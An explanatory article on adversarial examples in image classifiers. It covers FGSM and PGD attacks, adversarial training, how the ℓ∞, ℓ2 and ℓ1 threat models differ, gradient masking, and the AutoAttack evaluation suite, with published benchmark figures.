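# Explanations of adversarial robustness in deep networks

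## What are adversarial examples, and how does adversarial training work?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed very slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the same label. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. Deep neural networks, the standard tool for classifying images, have almost none by default. A network that correctly labels 95% of a set of small photographs can drop below 5% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered in this way. It helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem, and researchers still disagree about why it works.

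Research on adversarial examples is older than deep learning. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) dates it to 2004, when researchers found that small edits could get a spam email past a filter while leaving the message readable. Researchers still study adversarial examples partly for this kind of security, and partly for what the errors imply about networks. If a classifier changes its answer when nothing visible has changed, it must be relying on something other than what people rely on.

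### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label. The image is a list of numbers, 784 for a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and 3,072 for a colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. When the classifier is a neural network, its output also depends on its weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output for x fits the true label y. The loss is low when the network gives y a high probability, and high otherwise.

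Standard training lowers the loss using its gradient with respect to the weights. This gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and the training algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the method that computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input x while the weights stay fixed. The result, which is nearly all an attacker needs, is one number per pixel value, whose sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.

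*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes too small for the eye to notice could make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. The altered images often caused errors in other networks too, even ones with a different architecture or different training data.

### The definition, and the condition inside it

If a network f correctly labels an image x as y, an adversarial example with perturbation budget ε is an image x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, while the true label of x′ is still y. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

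Most work assumes, without checking, that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Without this condition, the definition would include images that no classifier could fairly be expected to label correctly. For example, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by a little more than 0.5 can turn any image into a flat grey square.

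The assumption that small perturbations preserve the true label can also fail. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) defined the true label as the answer of a "labelling oracle", in practice a group of people. They altered MNIST digits by hand within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, and the human labellers switched to a different digit in 88% of cases. At a budget of 0.3, they switched in 26%. One network had a certificate, a mathematical proof that for 87% of test digits no change within 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the network kept giving the old label to images that had become other digits, and the usual score counted this as robustness.

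The perturbation budget has to be small enough that the image's true label doesn't change. The common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues think the trade-off is not yet visible on harder image tasks, because nobody can train networks robust enough to show it.

### Finding adversarial examples: FGSM and PGD

Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with a slow numerical search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced this search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

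Close to x, the loss behaves roughly like a linear function. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then adding a change η raises the loss by about the sum of gᵢηᵢ over all pixel values. Under an ℓ∞ budget no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

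The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. That sum has one term for every pixel value, so thousands of negligible changes can together raise the loss a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to make a large ImageNet classifier mislabel a photograph. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of that type misclassify roughly 1% of clean digits.

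FGSM trusts the linear approximation all the way to the edge of the budget, and the gradient may have changed long before that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

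where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step has left it. For the ℓ∞ norm this is simple clipping. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The pixel may range from 92 to 108. If it stands at 107 and the gradient calls for another increase, the step takes it to 109 and the projection puts it back to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, so that several runs can explore different parts of the region.

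PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change available, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from a handful of images and networks, and it doesn't exclude a rare, much higher peak.

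### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small. They asked instead for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss for the given weights and image. The trainer then solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed attack succeeds on typical images, whatever method the attacker uses.

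Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training loop puts PGD in its place:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. With the weights fixed, run PGD on each image from a random start. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, keeping the original labels.
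4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient, and go on to the next batch.

The attack in step 2 always runs against the current weights, so the network can't simply memorise a fixed set of adversarial images. The attack adds seven gradient computations to each weight update.

Step 3 treats the altered image as a constant, although changing the weights would also change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, permits this if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training in their runs.

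Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error on FGSM-altered MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also tried adding random noise of the same size to every pixel, which takes less computation, but the error was still 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sum that FGSM maximises, so training on them teaches the network almost nothing about the worst case.

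Two numbers describe the result of all this. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within the budget. In practice researchers report the share that survives some particular attack, which is an upper limit on the true value, since a stronger attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues measured both for three copies of one large network on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255:

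| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

These are early figures, included for their pattern. The network trained on FGSM images does very well against FGSM but has no robustness to PGD. It even scores higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is suspicious because one-step attacks produce such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise the changes themselves. Training on PGD images gives real but partial robustness and lowers clean accuracy by about eight points.

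Network size also affects whether adversarial training works. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained on PGD images gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task well from clean images.

### Transfer between networks

An attacker who has no access to a network's weights cannot compute its gradients, but can often still fool it with adversarial examples made on another network. These examples transfer, meaning that an image altered to mislead one network tends to mislead another. Mądry and colleagues made PGD examples on a small standard network and tested them on a wider, separately trained one. The wide network's accuracy fell to 10.9% on these examples, and to zero on examples made on a second wide network with different random starting weights.

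Adversarial training weakens the effect. The wide network trained on PGD images kept 86.0% accuracy on examples made for a standard network, barely below its clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on examples made for another PGD-trained network, and to 50.0% when the same 7-step attack used its own gradients.

Different models also tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for a deep network and passed them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier gave the same label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. This would be surprising if adversarial examples arose by chance from one particular set of weights, so explaining why they transfer between models is a useful test for any theory of their origin.

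### Three meanings of "feature"

Most current explanations of adversarial examples refer to the features that a network learns. The word "feature" doesn't have the same meaning in all of them, and some apparent disagreements come from this alone.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. A feature is useful if its value correlates with the label, and robust if that correlation remains after the worst allowed change to the image. Under this definition, a feature exists in the data whether or not any classifier uses it.

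In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) use "feature" to mean the weight vector of a single neuron. One example is a filter in the first layer of an image classifier, which can be displayed as a small picture of the pattern the neuron responds to. Allen-Zhu and Li compare two features by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, where a value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction.

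A feature can also be a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the outputs of a layer's neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word this way. In its best-known example, which holds in some models that turn words into vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction represented gender. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and the work of Stevinson and colleagues both apply this meaning to adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues say they are not confident in any definition of a feature, but they reject "any function of the input" as too loose. They argue that cat and car are features while "cat plus car" is only a mixture of the two, though it would count as a feature under the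 definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

Two descriptions of adversarial training sound incompatible but can both be true of the same change in a network, because they use "feature" differently. Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial training prevents the classifier from relying on useful but non-robust features. Allen-Zhu and Li say that it neither removes the non-robust features a network has already learned nor adds new robust ones, but mostly cleans up a small part of each. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 1 on a single pixel value and an additional weight of 0.0054 on every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Removing the small weights barely turns the weight vector (the cosine between the old and new versions is 0.96), so to Allen-Zhu and Li this is the same feature in a purer form. Yet the largest shift that an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can cause in the neuron's input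 falls from 17.6ε to ε. Taken as functions of the image, the old and new neurons are therefore different features, and the second may well be robust where the first was not, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' description.

### Two questions

The three networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison had the same architecture and the same training photographs. Standard training left one of them with 3.5% robust accuracy, and adversarial training brought another to 45.8%. The architecture therefore allowed a much more robust set of weights, which standard training didn't find. More than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered, Stevinson and colleagues still call their mechanism poorly understood. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that there is more than one kind. Some exploit non-robust features of the data, while others appear to be bugs in one particular set of weights.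 Any explanation has to cover both why standard training produces such fragile networks and what adversarial training changes inside them.

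## What do ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds permit, and how does the choice change what is learned?

The robust accuracies in the CIFAR-10 comparison all assume an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget permits different perturbations, and networks trained against the two kinds of attacker learn to rely on different evidence.

### The two regions in 3,072 dimensions

The ℓ2 norm of a change to an image is its ordinary geometric length, while the ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest single entry. The set of all changes with norm at most ε is called a ball, whatever its shape. The ℓ2 ball is round, while the ℓ∞ ball is a cube because each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. For an image with d pixel values, the centre of each face of the cube is at ℓ2 distance ε from the cube's centre, and each corner is at distance ε√d. In two dimensions the corners are only about 1.4 times as far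 away as the face centres, but for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3072 pixel values, they are about 55 times as far.

An attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, makes a change of ℓ2 length 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Even a change drawn uniformly at random from the ℓ∞ cube has an ℓ2 length of about 1.0, twice the ℓ2 budget.

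An ℓ2 bound of 0.5 lets an attacker move 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255, or all of them by a little over 2/255. It also lets the attacker move a single value by 127/255, which the ℓ∞ bound forbids. Neither ball contains the other, although the ℓ∞ cube has the larger volume by a factor with nearly 700 digits. Volume is a poor guide to danger here because an attacker looks for the worst point in the region, not a typical one.

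Any change δ satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. A network that resisted every change of ℓ2 length up to 1.74 would therefore also resist every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. Conversely, covering the whole ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 would require an ℓ∞ guarantee of at least 0.5, which is roughly large enough for an attacker to turn any image flat grey.

### A linear classifier, solved exactly

For a linear classifier, the worst-case change to the input has a formula, so PGD is unnecessary. The classifier computes w·x + b and outputs +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the output is correct. Adding δ to x changes the margin by y times the sum of all wᵢδᵢ.

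Under an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step is exactly the worst-case change because the margin is linear in the image. It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst-case change shifts each pixel value in proportion to its weight and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives the general rule that the worst-case effect is ε times the *dual* norm of the weights. The ℓ1 norm is the dual of ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

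Take two weight vectors of ℓ2 length 1, one spread evenly over all pixel values and one with its whole weight on a single value:

| Weight vector | Size of each non-zero weight | Margin lost, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Margin lost, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 3,072 values | 0.018 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| On one value | 1 | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The ℓ2 attacker does the same damage to both, while the ℓ∞ attacker does 55 times as much to the spread-out vector.

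The two classifiers also start with different margins, so the single pixel isn't necessarily the better choice. Suppose that every pixel value leans towards the correct class by 0.02 on average. The spread-out classifier adds up these small leanings and gets a typical margin of 0.02 × 55.4, about 1.11. It still classifies correctly after the ℓ2 attack, which reduces the margin by 0.5, but not after the ℓ∞ attack, which reduces it by 1.74. Now suppose that one pixel value leans by 0.1 and the classifier uses only that pixel. Its margin falls to 0.069 under the ℓ∞ attack, which still gives the correct class, and to −0.4 under the ℓ2 attack, which doesn't. Whether a feature is robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense therefore depends on the norm.

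The norm matters just as much for the neuron that illustrated Allen-Zhu and Li's idea of purification. Removing its tiny weights made an ℓ∞ attack far weaker, but it reduces the effect of an ℓ2 attack with budget ε only from about 1.05ε to ε.

### Why ℓ∞ training favours sparse weights

To make a linear classifier robust to ℓ∞ attacks, training has to keep ‖w‖₁ small relative to the margin. Reducing the size of any weight by a small amount t lowers ‖w‖₁ by t, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. The pressure to shrink a weight is therefore the same at any size, and weights that contribute too little end up at exactly zero. The same reduction lowers ‖w‖₂ by about t·|wᵢ|/‖w‖₂, which is close to zero when wᵢ is small, so ℓ2 training tends to leave many small weights in place.

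The same contrast exists between two standard regression methods. The lasso penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights and gives sparse solutions, while ridge regression penalises the squared ℓ2 norm and doesn't. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training also gives sparse solutions, and compared ℓ2 adversarial training to ridge. The methods differ when a model has more weights than data points, so that many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Lasso and ridge approach the one with the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, respectively, only as the penalty goes to zero, whereas the corresponding adversarial training reaches it for every budget below some threshold.

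The earliest detailed account for classifiers comes from Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They take a loss of the form g(−margin), where g is convex and never decreases, as with the usual logistic loss. Leaving out the constant b, the loss under the worst ℓ∞ change is

$$g\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y\, w \cdot x\big)$$

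*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) calls ℓ∞ training of a linear network equivalent to ℓ1 regularisation. This is slightly too strong, because the penalty is inside the loss. Once an image's margin is well above ε‖w‖₁, g is nearly flat and the penalty has little effect on the weights, which never happens with the lasso.

Chalasani and colleagues' theorem describes one step of training. They define the strength aᵢ of an input as the average of y·xᵢ, after centring the data between the two classes. Take an input that is independent of all the others once the label is known, and whose weight already has the right sign. In one step of ℓ∞ adversarial training, the size of that weight changes on average by at most

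$$\bar g' \, \big(|a_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

where ḡ′, the average slope of the loss, is never negative. If the strength is below ε, the weight shrinks, and the further below it is, the stronger the push towards zero. In the example with 3,072 leanings of 0.02 and a budget of 0.031, every weight would shrink. The budget acts as a threshold, and ℓ∞ training prunes the inputs whose average evidence falls short of it.

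The theorem covers one average step and doesn't describe the weights at the end of training. A version for groups of inputs allows dependence within the group, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so closely related that the independence assumption is hard to meet unless the group is the whole image. It also applies only to single-layer networks.

### Sparse attributions in deep networks

Chalasani and colleagues measured attributions instead of weights to test whether the effect also occurs in deep networks. An attribution measures how much each input value contributed to the network's output. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real image. For a one-layer network, each pixel's attribution is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so sparse weights give sparse attributions.

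They scored sparseness with the Gini index, which is near 0 when the credit is spread evenly and near 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. (*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) uses the same index for the attribution maps of pruned networks.) The table gives the rise in the index over a model with standard training, and the clean accuracy lost in exchange, for ℓ∞ adversarial training and for standard training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights:

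| Dataset and model | Rise, ℓ∞ training | Accuracy lost | Rise, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deep network | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deep network | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deep network | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom records, linear model | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spam emails, linear model | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

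The two methods do about equally well for the linear models, as the theory predicts. Adversarial training does much better for the deep networks, and Chalasani and colleagues conclude that sparse attributions in deep networks don't necessarily come from sparse weights. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification* did report sparser weights in deep networks after ℓ∞ training, so both kinds of sparseness can occur, but sparse weights may not explain sparse attributions.

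The comparison has no network trained against an ℓ2 attacker, so it is unclear how much of the sparseness comes from the ℓ∞ norm and how much from adversarial training of any kind. The CIFAR-10 network was also probably trained with a perturbation bound far below 8/255, because it lost very little clean accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network lost about eight points.

The linear formula holds approximately for deep networks. If the margin is roughly linear near an image, a perturbation of size ε can reduce it by at most about ε times the dual norm of its gradient with respect to the image (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*). This gradient takes the place of w and differs from image to image, so a deep network can have a sparse gradient for each image and still use each pixel for at least one image.

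### Trained in one norm, attacked in another

Yan and colleagues also measured how well robustness carries over between norms. They included the ℓ1 norm as an attack budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. A budget of 12 lets an attacker swing 12 pixel values from one end of the scale to the other. These are their results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with the standard optimiser:

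| Adversarial training against | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞, 8/255 | Under ℓ2, 0.5 | Under ℓ1, 12 | Under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| ℓ2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| ℓ1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1, at random for each batch | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

The last column is usually called union accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every one of the attacks. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) had reported nearly the same pattern for the same kind of network, so the pattern doesn't depend on one laboratory's settings.

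Accuracies can be compared within a column, but comparing them across a row can mislead because which norm is harder depends on the chosen budgets. The ℓ∞-trained network does better under the ℓ2 attack (58.2%) than under the attack it trained for (45.8%) only because an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is mild next to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tripled the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, close to the ℓ2 length of a change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget, and found that a network trained on a mix of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks kept only 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2. With the ℓ∞ budget cut to 2/255 instead, ℓ1 became the hardest attack.

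The linear case suggests a plausible explanation for the 8.1%. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ1 attacker does damage in proportion to the largest single weight. The damage is 12 × 0.018, or 0.22, for the spread-out vector. The formula gives 12 for the single-pixel vector, though in practice the pixel can change by at most 1. ℓ∞ training pushes towards concentrated weights, which are the most vulnerable to an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot.

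The geometry of the norm balls can't fully explain the collapse, because the balls are the same for every network and the collapse depends on the architecture. Yan and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, against ℓ∞ attacks alone, and it kept 32.6% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack. Its union accuracy was 28.1%, close to the 29.6% of a transformer trained on both norms. Croce and Hein found a similar effect of architecture on ImageNet. Under ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 had 17.7% accuracy, while two ℓ∞-trained transformers had 40.1% and 45.3%.

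### Training for several norms at once

The direct way to make a network robust in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms is to run one attack per norm on every training image and train on whichever result raises the loss most. This method, called MAX, makes training take about three times as long. Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

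Croce and Hein noticed that the ℓ2 attack may be unnecessary. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so if it misses both the ℓ∞ ball and the ℓ1 ball, it also misses every straight line segment between them. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 12, the region that includes these segments contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.62, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two balls alone contain an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.22. Deep networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the idea by training with several pairs of budgets. The radius for the larger region was 0.62 for every pair, while the radius for the two balls alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. ℓ2 robustness was about the same for every pair, as expected if it depends on the larger region.

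Their method, E-AT, therefore trains on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks only, one kind per batch. Three passes through the data with E-AT raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%. MAX also reached 42.2%, and MSD 42.6%, but E-AT took 160 seconds per pass, compared with 466 for MAX and 306 for MSD. Three passes with E-AT also raised the union accuracy of a much larger network from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points.

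Progress since then has been slow. Jiang and Singh's RAMP method adds a term that pulls the network's output on an ℓ1 example towards its output on the ℓ∞ example when the network classifies the ℓ∞ example correctly. Their best results were 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP reached 44.6%, against 44.0% for MAX, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on statistics of the weights, and claims the best union accuracy so far at two other sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) routes each image among several expert networks. It reports 18.2% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, against 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a hundred-class version of ImageNet, against 35.8% for MSD.

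Papers do not all mean the same thing by "union" accuracy, so their figures may not be comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it to mean the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. By that measure, the ℓ∞-trained network in Yan and colleagues' table would score 52%, although it fails on more than 90% of images when the attacker may choose among all three norms.

### Norms and human perception

Both bounds use a small norm as a poor stand-in for "a change that doesn't matter to people". *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. People barely notice a slight shift or rotation, but the change can have a very large norm. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.1, sliding a CIFAR-10 image sideways by one pixel is a change of ℓ2 length 5.5, eleven times the usual budget. *Is current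 research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a change with a small norm can alter what people see if it removes an important edge, because a norm counts every pixel equally, while some pixels matter more to people than others.

Researchers adopted pixel norms largely out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used a pixel norm to measure their attacks. Half of those did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

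It's less clear what should replace these norms. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), people rated altered images, and the paper concluded that norms are unsuitable but that existing measures of image quality are a solid alternative. The human study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* also found norms unsuitable, but it found the same problem with structural similarity, one of the best-known quality measures, and with distances taken from inside a deep network.

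LPIPS, a popular learned distance fitted to human judgements of similarity, is itself vulnerable to adversarial changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes people can't see often alter which of two images a learned metric rates as closer to a third. *R-LPIPS* (2023) found changes that make the LPIPS distance large, but it still relied on a norm to keep those changes small, limiting them to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

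The main reason to keep using norms is that they make results easy to compare and check. Two laboratories that both test at ℓ∞ 8/255 allow the same set of changes, and anyone can check with one line of code whether an attack stayed within the bound. A learned distance depends on the weights of another network, which an attacker can also exploit. Norm balls also have simple enough shapes to make it feasible to prove that no change within them alters a network's prediction. A norm doesn't have to match human vision for these purposes, as long as the budget is small enough to preserve the true label. Robust accuracy then measures resistance only to changes within that budget, so a slightly rotated photograph may still fool the network.

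Training against norm-bounded attacks can help a little even against changes outside the norm balls. Croce and Hein attacked networks with eight kinds of change that none of them had been trained on, such as artificial fog, stickers and elastic distortion. The ℓ∞-trained network classified 2.0% of images correctly under all eight, and a network trained against attacks whose size was measured by LPIPS classified 8.0% correctly. The network trained with E-AT, which used only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, reached 15.9%.

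## How is robustness measured, and how robust are networks now?

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, so testing it with FGSM alone would have made it look robust. A single adversarial example proves that a network can be fooled on an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it can't, because the attack may be weak and no attack searches every change within the budget. Many published defences have done well in their own papers' tests and then failed against better attacks.

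### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the network is no harder to fool. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls this gradient masking, which it defines as occurring when the local gradient doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The network therefore appears perfectly robust under PGD, but the defence has made the attacker stronger. An attacker with a budget of 8 can push nearly any value over its nearest rounding boundary, which changes the network's input by 16 instead of at most 8.

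An attack adapted to this defence is easy to build. The attacker applies the rounding as usual when running the network forwards, but computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This trick, replacing a step's useless gradient with that of a smooth stand-in, is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). An attacker can also avoid the gradient altogether with a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs. (A white-box attack may use the weights and gradients too.)

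*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and then decompress each image to try to remove the perturbation. One defence, built on a compression model called Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used the gradient through the compressor, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA. Other compressors, designed to produce more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy to the same adapted attacks.

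Randomness can also mask gradients. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence processes each image in a randomly chosen way, and its loss around an image is full of spikes where gradient methods get stuck. Fixing the random choice made the loss surface much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained. The 2024 evaluation concluded that existing tests for gradient masking would have shown that the defence's original results were untrustworthy.

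One simple test of an attack is to give it a budget large enough to replace the image completely, at which point robust accuracy has to be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tried this on a ResNet-20, with a budget of 255 out of 255, and one iterative attack still left 16% accuracy, so that attack was failing. Another warning sign is a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one, because extra information shouldn't make an attacker weaker.

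### AutoAttack

These checks depend on someone thinking to run them and tuning the attack properly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a fixed test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail.

**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The steps start at twice the budget, to explore the whole region, and include momentum from the previous step. With 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since that check and the step size wasn't halved then. After halving, it restarts from the best point found.

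**APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, because cross-entropy can itself mask gradients. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose the correct class scores 12, the runner-up 2 and the third class −3. Multiplying every score by 20 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the runner-up's probability falls from about e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with almost exactly this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

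Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_π₁ is the highest score and z_π₃ is the third highest. In the example, the loss is −10/15, or about −0.67, both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss to push the input toward each of nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

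**FAB**, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary, then checks whether that change is within the budget. AutoAttack again uses nine target classes.

**Square Attack** is the black-box attack in the ensemble. It randomly changes square patches of the image, keeps the changes that move the network closer to a misclassification, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it directly.

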